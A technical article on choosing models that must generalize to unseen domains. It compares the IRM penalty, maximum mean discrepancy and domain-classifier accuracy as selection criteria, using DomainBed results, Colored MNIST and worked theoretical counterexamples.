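# Invariance penalties and domain discrepancy as criteria for choosing models that must work in new domains

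## Choosing a model for unseen domains, and the three values proposed for the choice

Domain generalization means training a model on data from several sources so that it works on data from another source that was unavailable for training. Each source, such as a hospital, a camera or a photo collection, is called a domain (or "environment" in many papers) and has its own distribution of examples. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) used chest X-rays from four sites and intensive-care records from four regions, because earlier studies had found that models for X-rays, MRI scans and pathology slides perform markedly worse at other institutions.

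Developers usually train several models, with different hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate), random seeds and stopping points, and then have to pick one. In ordinary machine learning, they can hold out some data and pick the model with the highest accuracy on it, because the held-out data follow the same distribution as the data the model will be used on. In domain generalization, the chosen model has to work on an unseen domain, called the test domain. The held-out data follow a different distribution from the data in that domain, which developers don't have.

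Researchers have therefore looked for a selection criterion, a number computed from the training domains alone, for choosing among trained models. Three values are often proposed: a low invariant-risk-minimization (IRM) penalty, a low maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), and a low accuracy of a classifier that tries to predict the domain. Each measures whether a model treats the training domains alike in some sense. Researchers hope that a model which does so will treat a new domain the same way. This is an assumption, but as Arjovsky (2019) points out in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, the problem has no solution without assumptions about the task.

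### Colored MNIST

The standard method of training is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which pools the data from all training domains and minimizes the average loss. ERM uses any feature that predicts the label, whatever the reason. Suppose most photographs of cows show green pasture, 80% in one country and 90% in another. A green background then predicts "cow" well in both countries but fails on a beach. Background is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the training domains but its relation to the label changes elsewhere. The animal's shape is an invariant feature, with the same relation to the label in every domain.

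*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) turned this story into a small test problem, Colored MNIST, which much of the later argument relies on. It uses the grey images of handwritten digits from MNIST, labelling digits 0 to 4 as 0 and digits 5 to 9 as 1. The researchers then flipped a random quarter of the labels, so that digit shape matches the final label in 75% of images, and coloured each image red or green. Colour matches the final label in 80% of images in the first training domain, 90% in the second, and 10% in the test domain.

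A model that uses only colour therefore scores 80% and 90% in the training domains and 10% in the test domain. A model that uses only shape scores 75% in every domain, the best possible without colour because the labels are flipped at random.

| Model | Training domains, accuracy (%) | Test domain, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only, in theory | 85 | 10 |
| Shape only, in theory | 75 | 75 |
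| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |

The last three rows are averages over ten runs by Arjovsky and colleagues. ERM behaves almost like the colour rule. Its 87.4% training accuracy is higher than colour and shape together allow on fresh images, so the network presumably memorized part of its training set. Ranking these models by accuracy in the training domains would put the two that fail at the top.

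### DomainBed and its three selection methods

For some years papers on domain generalization reported gains over ERM while choosing their models in different ways, or without stating how. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argued that an algorithm without a rule for choosing its hyperparameters is incomplete, and built a benchmark, DomainBed, to compare algorithms on equal terms. The first version has seven image datasets and nine algorithms. For each dataset DomainBed hides one domain at a time, trains on the others with 20 random hyperparameter settings per algorithm, and picks one of the 20 models by each of three methods:

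- Training-domain validation keeps back a fifth of each training domain, pools these parts, and takes the model with the best accuracy on them. It assumes that test examples resemble training examples.
- Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation trains with the same settings several times, each time without one of the training domains, and measures accuracy on the missing one. The settings with the best average win, and a final model trains on all the domains. The assumption is that training and test domains are draws from one common population of domains.
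- Oracle selection uses labelled data from the test domain. A real developer lacks such data, so the result serves only as a reference point. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed 20 looks per algorithm, one for each setting, and no early stopping.

The study, repeated three times with new random choices, required training 45,900 networks in total. One of the nine algorithms adds the MMD between the domains' features to the training loss, and its results show how much the selection method matters.

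| Selection method | MMD, all datasets | ERM, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | MMD, Colored MNIST | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 66.8 | 67.0 | 66.0 | 51.8 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 64.7 | 63.8 | 62.9 | 42.6 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Oracle | 69.4 | 68.9 | 69.2 | 63.4 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

The MMD algorithm averages slightly below ERM under training-domain validation but has the highest average of all nine algorithms under the other two methods. A paper that tuned MMD on the test domain and ERM in the ordinary way would report a gain of 2.4 points (69.4 against 67.0), but the gain falls to 0.5 when ERM is also tuned on the test domain. On Colored MNIST, averaged over all three choices of test domain, IRM's advantage over ERM is nearly 12 points with test-domain (oracle) validation, about 2 points with leave-one-domain-out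 and nothing with training-domain validation. Leave-one-domain-out does especially badly there, probably because the dataset has only three domains, so holding out one for testing and another for validation leaves a single domain to train on.

These averages apply only to the first version of the benchmark, and later versions cover more algorithms. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues counted fifteen methods and described the same main finding, that none consistently beats ERM. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) still listed a better selection method as something DomainBed leaves to others.

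### How validation accuracy can mislead

In Colored MNIST, accuracy on held-out training data is a poor guide to accuracy in unseen domains because the held-out images have the same colour pattern as the rest. Holding out a whole domain can also fail, as Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021) showed in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization Analysis via Influence Function*. They judged models by worst-domain accuracy, the lowest accuracy over all the domains a model might be applied to, including those where the colour pattern is reversed. In one experiment, they held out each of three Colored MNIST domains in turn. Each time, ERM beat IRM on the held-out domain but had lower worst-domain accuracy.

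In another experiment, Ye and colleagues tested the choice of a single hyperparameter, the penalty weight. They trained models with IRM and a related method, V-REx, on two domains in which colour disagreed with the label in 0% and 10% of images, using five weights from 0 to 1,000 and 500 runs for each weight. Larger weights gave steadily better worst-domain accuracy. On a held-out domain with 20% disagreement, however, larger weights gave lower accuracy, as expected, because colour is right 80% of the time there and shape only 75%. The results were less clear with 30% disagreement. Held-out accuracy was highest at a weight of 50, but models trained with that weight had a worst-domain accuracy below that of random guessing. Colour is still right in 70% of images in this held-out domain, so a model that relies on it loses little accuracy there.

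Ye and colleagues concluded that what matters is how far the held-out domain lies from the worst one. If the three domains are pictures of cows in grassland, woods and forest, a model that detects green will do well in all of them. In *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) found the same mismatch within single training runs of IRM, V-REx and CORAL (a method that matches the means and covariances of features across domains). Checkpoints with high validation accuracy often did poorly on the test domain, which they attributed to the spurious correlation in the validation set.

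All this evidence comes from problems in which a spurious feature's correlation with the label reverses, so it may not apply to every dataset. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that in their other six datasets, the domain changes how the images look but probably not their correct labels. On those datasets, plain validation accuracy is a strong baseline that any new criterion has to beat.

### Invariance as a test: from causal inference to the IRM penalty

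Choosing by invariance is older than these benchmarks. In 2016 Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen proposed invariant causal prediction, a way to find the causes of a label from data gathered in several domains. For every subset of the candidate variables, the method fits a regression in each domain and tests whether the errors have the same distribution everywhere. It discards the subsets that fail and keeps only the variables that all the remaining subsets share, on the reasoning that the direct causes of the label predict it in the same way in every domain, as long as nobody interferes with the label itself.

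A small example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows the logic and a weakness. Let $X_1$ be a random variable with variance $\sigma^2$, let $Y$ be $X_1$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and let $X_2$ be $Y$ plus noise of variance 1, so that $X_1$ is a cause of $Y$ and $X_2$ is an effect. Suppose there are two domains, with $\sigma^2$ equal to 10 and 20. Regressing $Y$ on $X_1$ gives a coefficient of 1 in both. Regressing $Y$ on $X_2$ gives $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\tfrac12)$, which is 0.952 in the first domain and 0.976 in the second, and this small difference reveals that $X_2$ is spurious. But the errors of the regression on $X_1$ have variance 10 in the first domain and 20 in the second, so a test that requires equal error distributions rejects $X_1$ as well as $X_2$. The method also has to search a number of subsets that doubles with each added variable, and it needs meaningful variables,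 which pixels are not.

Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the search over variables by a condition on learned features. Write a model as a feature extractor $\Phi$ followed by a classifier $w$. The features are invariant if one and the same $w$ is optimal in every training domain. For the usual losses this amounts to

$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e)=h] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'})=h]$$

for every pair of domains $e, e'$ and every feature value $h$ that occurs in both. In words: once the features are known, the domain adds nothing to the expected label. To check this exactly one would have to find the best classifier anew in each domain for each candidate $\Phi$, which is expensive. The IRM penalty is a cheap substitute. It takes the model's whole output $f$, multiplies it by a dummy number $w$, and measures how steeply each domain's loss $R^e$ changes with $w$ at $w=1$:

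$$\text{IRM penalty}(f)=\sum_e \left\| \nabla_{w}\, R^e(w\cdot f)\big|_{w=1} \right\|^2 .$$

If the slope is zero in a domain, rescaling the output would not lower the loss there. If the slope is zero in every domain, the model's outputs are scaled correctly for all of them.

On Colored MNIST the penalty of the two simple rules can be worked out by hand. Suppose a model looks at one binary cue and gives the label it indicates a probability $q$, and the cue is right with frequency $p_e$ in domain $e$. With the cross-entropy loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label), the slope is $a(q-p_e)$, where $a=\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$ is the size of the model's raw output. Shape is right 75% of the time in both training domains, so a shape model with $q=0.75$ has zero slope in each and zero penalty. Colour is right 80% of the time in one domain and 90% in the other. ERM gives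 a colour model $q=0.85$, which is overconfident in the first domain and underconfident in the second. The slopes are $+0.087$ and $-0.087$, and each domain contributes 0.0075 to the penalty. No value of $q$ above one half makes both slopes zero for colour, and IRM uses this to distinguish colour from shape.

V-REx, which David Krueger and colleagues proposed in 2020, uses a simpler penalty, the variance of the loss across the training domains. The colour model has a loss of 0.509 in the first domain and 0.336 in the second, a variance of 0.0075. The shape model has a loss of 0.562 in both, so its variance is zero. The V-REx and IRM penalties agree on this problem, but they differ when one domain is noisier than another. In the regression example above, the correct predictor $X_1$ has a squared error of 10 in one domain and 20 in the other, so its V-REx penalty is large while its IRM penalty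 is zero.

Neither penalty is useful alone. A model that always outputs zero has an IRM penalty of exactly zero, because multiplying zero by $w$ changes nothing, but it also predicts nothing. Arjovsky and colleagues relied on the ordinary loss to exclude such models, and left open whether other predictors that are not invariant could have both a low loss and a low penalty. Some can, and *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives simple problems in which training with the penalty generalizes worse than ERM. The domains must also differ, because every feature looks invariant across domains that follow the same distribution, such as two random halves of one dataset.

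### MMD and the domain classifier

The other two values do not use the labels. They compare the distributions of a model's features in different domains, and any such measure is commonly called a domain discrepancy.

MMD starts from a kernel $k(x,y)$, a function that gives a similarity score to a pair of examples. A common choice is a Gaussian of their distance, near 1 for neighbours and near 0 for examples far apart. For distributions $P$ and $Q$,

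$$\text{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)],$$

where $x,x'$ are independent draws from $P$ and $y,y'$ from $Q$. The formula takes average similarity within each domain and subtracts average similarity between them. If the two distributions are the same, the terms cancel. With a Gaussian kernel the reverse also holds: only identical distributions give zero. With more than two training domains one averages over the pairs.

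A domain classifier is a classifier trained to guess, from a model's features, which domain an example came from. If it does no better than chance, the features carry no trace of the domain. For two domains in equal shares there is an exact formula for the best accuracy that any classifier can reach:

$$\text{best accuracy}=\tfrac12\big(1+\text{TV}(P,Q)\big).$$

TV is the total variation distance, which for a feature with finitely many values is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Many papers rescale the classifier's error rate $\varepsilon$ into the proxy A-distance, $2(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance and 2 when it is always right.

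Suppose a feature records whether an X-ray carries a portable scanner's mark, and the mark appears in 80% of images from hospital A and 50% from hospital B. The total variation distance is 0.3. The best guess is "A" if the mark is present and "B" otherwise. This is right for 80% of images from A and 50% from B, an average of 65%, which matches the formula. The proxy A-distance is 0.6. With a kernel that scores 1 for equal values and 0 otherwise, the squared MMD is $0.68+0.50-2\times0.50=0.18$. On real data, a trained classifier usually falls short of the best possible one, so its accuracy tends to understate the distance. MMD needs no training but depends on the kernel.

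The case for wanting these numbers low comes from a theorem by Shai Ben-David and colleagues, published in 2010. For a classifier $h$ with error $\varepsilon_S(h)$ on a source domain and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ on a target domain, and leaving aside terms for sample size,

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le \varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\, d(S,T)+\lambda^* .$$

Here $d(S,T)$ measures how well classifiers of a given family can tell the two domains apart, and $\lambda^*$ is the lowest combined error that any single classifier of the family achieves on both. If the features make the domains hard to distinguish, and both the source error and $\lambda^*$ are small, the target error must also be small. A domain classifier's accuracy is a practical proxy for $d$.

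This theorem does not directly give a selection rule, for two reasons. First, its distance runs from the training domain to the test domain, and a developer with no test data can only measure distances among training domains. Second, $\lambda^*$ depends on labels in the target domain, so it can grow undetected while $d$ shrinks. How closely discrepancy tracks test accuracy in practice has to be measured on large sets of trained networks. Arjovsky and colleagues also raised an objection in principle. In their regression example, the cause $X_1$ has variance 10 in one domain and 20 in the other, so a method that requires equal feature distributions will discard the only feature that works in every domain.

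### Three uses of the same number

Researchers use MMD, the IRM penalty and domain-classifier accuracy in three roles each, and often mistake evidence about one role for evidence about another.

When the value is used as a training penalty, the loss is the average error plus $\lambda$ times the penalty, and $\lambda=0$ gives ERM. DomainBed tested this use and found that no algorithm beat ERM's average by more than one point under any selection method. This is evidence about training with MMD or IRM, but it doesn't show whether a developer who has trained a hundred models by ERM should pick the one with the lowest MMD.

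When the value serves as a selection criterion, training does not optimize it, and the developer computes it on finished models using data from the training domains. Penalizing a value during training can make it less useful for selection. Once training has pushed every candidate's MMD close to zero, the small differences that remain may carry little information. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also mention a hybrid, proposed by Isabela Albuquerque and colleagues, that chooses the model by its full training loss, including the penalty.

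The value can also serve as a distance between the training data and unlabelled test data. Yu and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic system trained on patients from Beijing and Shanghai. Its makers have images but no diagnoses from hospitals in Guangzhou, and they want to predict how well the system will do there. In this setting, $d(S,T)$ in the theorem can at least be estimated. Success here is not evidence that distances among Beijing, Shanghai and other training cities would have picked the right model, so Yu and colleagues treat evaluation with unlabelled test data and evaluation with no test data as separate fields.

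### How to judge a criterion

To test a criterion, researchers train many models, compute the criterion for each from the training domains, and then measure each model's accuracy in the test domain. They summarize how well the criterion matches that accuracy in one of two ways.

One summary over all the models is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares their ranking by the criterion with their ranking by test accuracy. It is 1 if the rankings agree, $-1$ if they are opposite, and about 0 if they are unrelated. For $n$ models it is $1-6\sum d_i^2/(n(n^2-1))$, where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of model $i$. Lower penalties and discrepancies are supposed to be better, so a useful criterion correlates negatively with accuracy unless the researcher flips the sign first.

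The other summary is the test accuracy of the one model that the criterion picks, which is the only model the developer ends up using. The two summaries can disagree badly. If a criterion ranks the worst of ten models first and the other nine after it in their correct order, the rank correlation is $+0.45$, which is respectable for this field, but the developer deploys the worst model. A criterion that ranks the best model first and the other nine in reverse order has a correlation of $-0.45$, even though it picks the best model. The correlation also depends on which models are in the pool, and adding a few dozen failed training runs will make almost any sensible criterion look good.

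The chosen model's accuracy needs two baselines, training-domain validation as the lower one and oracle selection as the upper one. In DomainBed's first version, the gap between them is small on average, at 1.9 points for ERM, 2.6 for MMD and 3.2 for IRM, but the gap varies widely across the seven datasets. Colored MNIST alone accounts for about 2.6 of IRM's 3.2 points and 1.7 of MMD's 2.6. Terra Incognita, whose domains are the places where its photographs were taken, also leaves room for a better criterion, with gaps of 5.5 points for ERM, 3.4 for MMD and 3.0 for IRM. On the other five datasets the gap is never above 2.1 points for any of the three, so even a perfect criterion could improve accuracy only slightly there, at least with these algorithms and these 20 settings each.

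## Two constructed problems where a spurious predictor has zero or almost zero IRM penalty

A model that always outputs zero has zero IRM penalty, so a developer who ranked candidates by the penalty alone would put it ahead of every working model. Networks whose outputs have shrunk towards zero would also rank high. The natural remedy is to choose the candidate with the lowest training loss among those with the lowest penalty, which excludes the zero model.

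This rule is unsafe if a model can use a spurious feature to lower its training loss while keeping its penalty at zero. Theorists have constructed two problems in which such models exist. Both assume unlimited examples from each training domain, so more data from the same domains would not help.

### Two bits, one for shape and one for colour

Pritish Kamath and colleagues, in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced Colored MNIST to two bits. The label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The shape bit $X_1$ is a copy of $Y$ whose sign flips with probability $\alpha$, which is the same in every domain. The colour bit $X_2$ is a copy of $Y$ whose sign flips with probability $\beta_e$, which varies from domain to domain. In the original Colored MNIST, $\alpha$ is 0.25, and $\beta_e$ is 0.2 in one training domain and 0.1 in the other.

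A predictor $f$ gives a number for each of the four combinations of bits, and its loss is the average of $(f-Y)^2$. (Kamath and colleagues use half this loss.) The predictor $f=0$ has a loss of 1. With $\alpha=0.25$, the penalty works as intended. ERM's predictor relies on colour and has a loss of 1.97 in a domain with a flip rate of 0.9. Among predictors with zero penalty, the one with the lowest training loss is $f=0.5X_1$, which ignores colour and has a loss of 0.75 in every domain.

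The trouble appears when the shape bit is more reliable. To see why, take predictors of the form $f=uX_1+vX_2$, which covers every predictor whose output changes sign when both bits do. Write $a=1-2\alpha$ and $b_e=1-2\beta_e$. These are the average products $\mathbb{E}[X_1Y]$ and $\mathbb{E}[X_2Y]$, and the two bits have an average product of $ab_e$ with each other. The slope in the IRM penalty is $2(\mathbb{E}[f^2]-\mathbb{E}[fY])$, so it is zero in domain $e$ exactly when

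$$u^2+v^2+2uv\,ab_e = ua+vb_e .$$

Each training domain gives one such equation, an ellipse in the plane of $u$ and $v$. Subtracting the equations of two domains with different flip rates leaves

$$v\,(2ua-1)=0 .$$

If $v=0$, the predictor ignores colour, and the equation allows only $u=0$ (the zero model) and $u=a$ (the invariant predictor). But $v$ need not be zero if $u=1/(2a)$. Putting that value back into either equation gives two more solutions,

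$$u=\frac{1}{2a},\qquad v=\pm\sqrt{\frac12-\frac{1}{4a^2}} .$$

They exist only if the number under the root is positive, which requires $a^2>\tfrac12$, so $\alpha<0.1464$ or $\alpha>0.8536$. In the second range, the shape bit is usually wrong and the situation mirrors the first. Colored MNIST, with 25% noise, lies outside both ranges, but with 10% noise it would lie in the first.

These solutions depend only on $a$, not on the colour-flip rate $\beta_e$. Both extra predictors have zero penalty in every domain of this family, so adding training domains from the family cannot rule them out. The failure comes from the penalty itself, because more predictors have zero penalty than satisfy the original definition of invariance.

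### The case of 10% noise

Here $\alpha=0.1$, and the two training domains have colour-flip rates of 0.2 and 0.25. Shape now predicts the label better than colour does. It is right 90% of the time, while colour is right 80% and 75% of the time in the two domains. The test domain has a flip rate of 0.9, so colour is wrong 90% of the time there. The table gives each predictor's output multiplied by the sign of the shape bit.

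| Predictor | Output when the bits agree | Output when they disagree | IRM penalty | Mean training error | Error in the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.938 | 0.446 | 0.000014 | 0.311 | 0.607 |
| Invariant (shape only) | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0 | 0.360 | 0.360 |
| Extra solution, $v>0$ | 0.956 | 0.294 | 0 | 0.318 | 0.765 |
| Extra solution, $v<0$ | 0.294 | 0.956 | 0 | 0.682 | 0.235 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

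(For ERM in the test domain, Kamath and colleagues print a halved loss of 0.28, but the predictor they give works out at 0.304, which is the 0.607 above.)

Four predictors have a penalty of zero, and selection by training error then picks the one with $v>0$. Its error more than doubles in the test domain, while the invariant predictor's stays at 0.36. It also puts more weight on the colour bit than ERM does, 0.33 against 0.25. As the penalty's weight in the training objective rises from zero to infinity, the best predictor moves smoothly from ERM's solution to this one.

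The extra predictor's error in a domain is $0.5-0.331\,b_e$, so its training error depends only on the average flip rate of the training domains. When that average is below about 0.29, this predictor has a lower training error than the invariant one, and when it is above 0.71, the solution with $v<0$ does. Between the two values, selecting by training error gives the invariant predictor. A developer can't tell which of these ranges the training domains fall in without knowing which feature is spurious.

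*Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) frames the problem as a trade-off between training loss and penalty. For flip rates of 0.11 and 0.4, the extra predictor has the same penalty as the invariant one and a lower training loss. Any score that combines the two with positive weights therefore ranks the invariant predictor below the extra one.

A predictor that uses colour can have zero slope in both domains because the slope is a single average per domain, and errors of opposite sign can cancel in it. The next table compares the extra predictor's output with the average label it should match, again multiplied by the sign of the shape bit.

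| | Output | Average label, flip rate 0.2 | Average label, flip rate 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits agree | 0.956 | 0.946 | 0.929 |
| Bits disagree | 0.294 | 0.385 | 0.500 |

The predictor is too confident when the bits agree and not confident enough when they disagree. Rescaling all outputs by a common factor would correct one mistake and worsen the other, so the loss is flat at a factor of 1. The shortcut with a single multiplier therefore doesn't detect that the predictor violates the original condition for invariance. That condition requires examples with the same feature value to have the same average label in every domain, but the average in the last row is 0.385 in one domain and 0.500 in the other.

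### What the developer would lose

The extra predictor's output always has the sign of the shape bit, since 0.956 and 0.294 are both positive. Its accuracy is therefore 90% in every domain, including the test domain, the same as the invariant predictor's. The colour bit can never overrule the shape bit, because $v$ would have to exceed $u$, which by the formulas requires $a^2>1$, and that is impossible. Under squared loss, choosing the extra predictor in this problem distorts the model's confidence but does not change its decisions. A hospital that reads the output as a probability would be harmed by the wrong choice, but one that uses only the yes-or-no answer would be unaffected.

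The same thing happens at lower noise with the logistic loss, which classifiers normally use. Kamath and colleagues found extra solutions when $\alpha$ is below 0.077. At $\alpha=0.05$ with flip rates of 0.1 and 0.2, the invariant predictor gives its predicted label a probability of 95%, while the extra predictor gives 99.3% when the bits agree and 71% when they disagree. The extra predictor again has the lower training loss, as long as colour flips in less than a quarter of cases.

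The effect was weaker in real networks. Kamath and colleagues trained small networks on Colored MNIST images with squared loss, using 100 random choices of hyperparameters and training split for ERM and for IRM. They also selected one run of each algorithm by its training objective, which for IRM was the loss plus a million times the penalty. On the original problem, IRM's runs had clearly lower test loss than ERM's, but selecting on the training domains gave a model that did notably worse in the test domain than one that always outputs zero. On the version with 10% noise, the two algorithms did about equally well, and the selected model of each was about as good as the zero model. The theory had predicted that IRM would do worse than ERM, and this was clearer in a network that processed colour and shape in separate branches, particularly when colour was the invariant feature and shape the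 spurious one.

These runs are direct evidence about selecting among trained networks by a penalized loss, though only for one dataset and one small architecture. They suggest that this selection can fail even where training with the penalty helps, as it did on the original problem.

Breaking ties by training loss can select a model that does worse in new domains, even when every tied model is truly invariant. Kamath and colleagues built a family of domains with two inputs, each taking the values $-1$, 0 and 1. In every domain the average label is $0.3X_1$ given the first input alone and $0.3X_2$ given the second alone, so $f=0.3X_1$ and $f=0.3X_2$ are both invariant in the strict sense. But the second input is zero, and so uninformative, more often in some domains than in others. The first predictor has a squared error of 0.94 in every domain, while the second has an error of $0.94+0.18\,\theta$,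 where $\theta$ depends on the domain and lies between $-1/6$ and $1/3$. If $\theta$ is negative in all the training domains, the second predictor has the lower error in each of them, but its error rises to 1 in a domain with $\theta=1/3$, the same as the zero model's.

Invariance across the training domains also may not extend to new ones. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, the shape bit is wrong 10% of the time throughout an infinite set of training domains, and its error rate starts to climb only outside that set, so no penalty computed on the training domains could detect this. They also proved that invariance does carry over when the domains depend on their parameters through a sufficiently smooth (analytic) function, and that two domains are enough in most such families with finitely many inputs and labels. That result is for the original definition of invariance. For the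 version with a single multiplier, they needed a continuous range of training domains.

### Spurious features that cancel out

In the two-bit problem the wrong choice costs confidence. In the other problem it can cost almost all of the accuracy. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed a model with many features instead of two bits. The label $y$ is $+1$ with a fixed probability and $-1$ otherwise. Given the label, nature draws two groups of features:

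$$z_c\sim\mathcal N(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I),\qquad z_e\sim\mathcal N(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I).$$

The $d_c$ invariant features in $z_c$ have the same mean and variance in every domain. The mean $\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$ of the $d_e$ spurious features in $z_e$ depend on the domain. The model receives a scrambled version of all these features, such as the pixels of an image, and could in principle recover them from it. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect spurious features to far outnumber training domains in high-dimensional data.

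When the scrambling and the model's feature extractor are both linear, whether a model with zero penalty can use spurious features depends on the number of training domains, $E$. If $E>d_e$, then apart from degenerate cases every model with zero penalty and a non-zero classifier ignores the spurious features. If $E\le d_e$ and the domains' means are linearly independent, some models with zero penalty use spurious features and have a lower training loss than the best invariant model. Choosing among zero-penalty models by training loss therefore again favors a model that uses spurious features.

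Suppose there are two training domains and two spurious features, each with variance 1. For examples with a positive label, the spurious features average $(1,2)$ in one domain and $(2,1)$ in the other. Each feature's average differs between the domains, but their sum averages 3 in both. The sum has the same relation to the label in both domains, so a model that uses only the sum has the same optimal classifier in each, and its IRM penalty is zero.

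Let the single invariant feature have mean 1 and variance 1, and let the two labels be equally common. In the test domain, the spurious features are reversed and have mean $(-1,-2)$ for positive labels. The accuracies follow from the normal distribution.

| Features used | IRM penalty | Accuracy in both training domains (%) | Accuracy in the test domain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature | 0 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
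| Sum of the spurious features | 0 | 98.3 | 1.7 |
| Invariant feature and the sum | 0 | 99.0 | 6.8 |

The middle row is an instance of a theorem by Rosenfeld and colleagues. If $E\le d_e$ and the combined spurious signal is stronger than the invariant one, some zero-penalty model uses only spurious features and makes fewer training errors than the best invariant model. In their small numerical examples, such a model existed until the number of training domains came near $d_e-d_c$.

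Unlike the extra two-bit predictors, the sum satisfies the original definition of invariance on the training domains, so a more exact version of the IRM penalty would also be zero. The sum has the same distribution in both training domains, so the MMD is zero and no domain classifier can do better than chance. Accuracy on held-out training data doesn't help either, because it is highest for the models that fail. A developer could not reject the sum using anything computed from this feature alone in these two domains.

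A third training domain would usually solve this problem. If its positive examples average $(1,0)$, the sum averages 1 there and the penalty is no longer zero. With two spurious features, three domains whose means do not lie on one line rule out every combination. More spurious features require more domains, however, and PACS and VLCS, two of DomainBed's photo collections, have four domains each, which leaves three for training after one is held out for testing. If photographs vary between collections in more than three independent ways that correlate with the label, three training domains are too few to rule out every combination.

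The theorem shows that such a model exists but does not establish that training produces it. ERM trained on the two-domain example would use all three features in whatever proportion lowers its loss. Still, a penalty-then-loss rule favors the model with the lowest loss among those with zero penalty, and in this setting that model uses spurious features.

### Almost zero penalty without linearity

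Rosenfeld and colleagues found that even a large number of domains may not be enough for non-linear models such as neural networks. Their construction has three steps.

1. In the space of spurious features, draw a ball around each training domain's mean for positive labels and another around its mean for negative labels. Make the balls large enough to hold nearly all the training examples.
2. Inside the balls, let the model use only the invariant features.
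3. Outside the balls, let it use all features in the way ERM does.

On nearly all the training data this model is identical to the best invariant predictor. For variances of 1, the share of training examples that fall outside the balls is at most

$$p=\exp\!\big(-d_e\min(\epsilon-1,(\epsilon-1)^2)/8\big),$$

where $\epsilon>1$ sets the size of the balls, whose radius is $\sqrt{\epsilon d_e}$. With 100 spurious features and $\epsilon=2$, $p$ is about 0.000004, or four examples in a million. The IRM penalty is smaller still, because it shrinks with the square of $p$. In a finite sample a developer might not have a single example on which the two models differ.

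If a new domain's mean is far enough from all the training means and their mirror images, almost all the domain's examples fall outside the balls, and the model behaves like ERM on them. The required distance grows with $\sqrt{d_e}$, which is also the typical distance of an example from its own domain's mean. If the spurious correlations also reverse strongly enough, and the training domains are alike enough for ERM's classifier to do reasonably well in each, the model is wrong on at least about 97.5% of the new domain's examples.

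Rosenfeld and colleagues show in corollaries that the same argument covers V-REx and several similar penalties. They conclude that IRM does not fundamentally improve on ERM in this regime, because ERM already does well when the test domain is close to the training domains, and a low penalty does not ensure good performance when the test domain is far away.

That conclusion is stronger than the theorem. A network would have to learn a sharp switch at the edge of a region that contains practically all its training data, and nothing in that data rewards a switch there. Rosenfeld and colleagues answer that the construction will often have a slightly lower loss than the invariant predictor, so an ideal optimizer would favor it. Whether ordinary training finds anything like it is an empirical question that the proof does not address. Kamath and colleagues point out that the example also relies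 on training domains that barely overlap, so that a model can in effect memorize where each one lies. The construction does not carry over to domains that overlap heavily.

Despite these objections, a more modest lesson for model selection holds. The penalty depends only on a network's behaviour on the training examples, so two networks that agree on those examples have the same penalty, however much they differ on other inputs.

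### Repairs and their guarantees

Several groups have proposed replacements for the penalty. Most designed them for training, but a developer could also compute them on finished models, so they can be tried on the problems above.

The simplest repair adds the V-REx penalty, the variance of the loss across domains. Chen and colleagues proved that the two penalties together admit exactly the truly invariant predictors in every two-bit problem. In the 10% case, the V-REx penalty excludes the extra predictor because its error is 0.302 in one training domain and 0.335 in the other, while the invariant predictor's error is 0.36 in both. Once the extra predictors are excluded, only the invariant predictor and the zero model remain, and the invariant predictor has the lower training loss. The guarantee does not extend to the Gaussian example with two domains, where the sum of the spurious features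 has the same loss in both and so also has zero V-REx penalty.

In 2021 Khezeli, Blaas and colleagues, in *On Invariance Penalties for Risk Minimization*, traced part of the difficulty to the scale of the learned features. Let $G_e=\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]$ be the Gramian of the features in domain $e$, the matrix of their average products, and let $w_e^*$ be the best linear classifier on those features in that domain. For the squared loss,

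$$R^e(w)=R^e(w_e^*)+\big\|G_e^{1/2}(w-w_e^*)\big\|^2 .$$

The last term is the excess loss in the domain from using the shared classifier $w$ instead of the domain's own best one, and Khezeli and colleagues use it as the new penalty. The IRM penalty is $4\|G_e(w-w_e^*)\|^2$, which weights each direction in feature space by the square of its eigenvalue in $G_e$. Suppose a feature has an average square of 0.01 and its coefficient is off by 10. The excess loss is 1, equal to the loss from always predicting zero when labels are $\pm1$, but the IRM penalty is only 0.04. The new penalty is also in the same units as the loss, so it is easier to judge whether a value is small.

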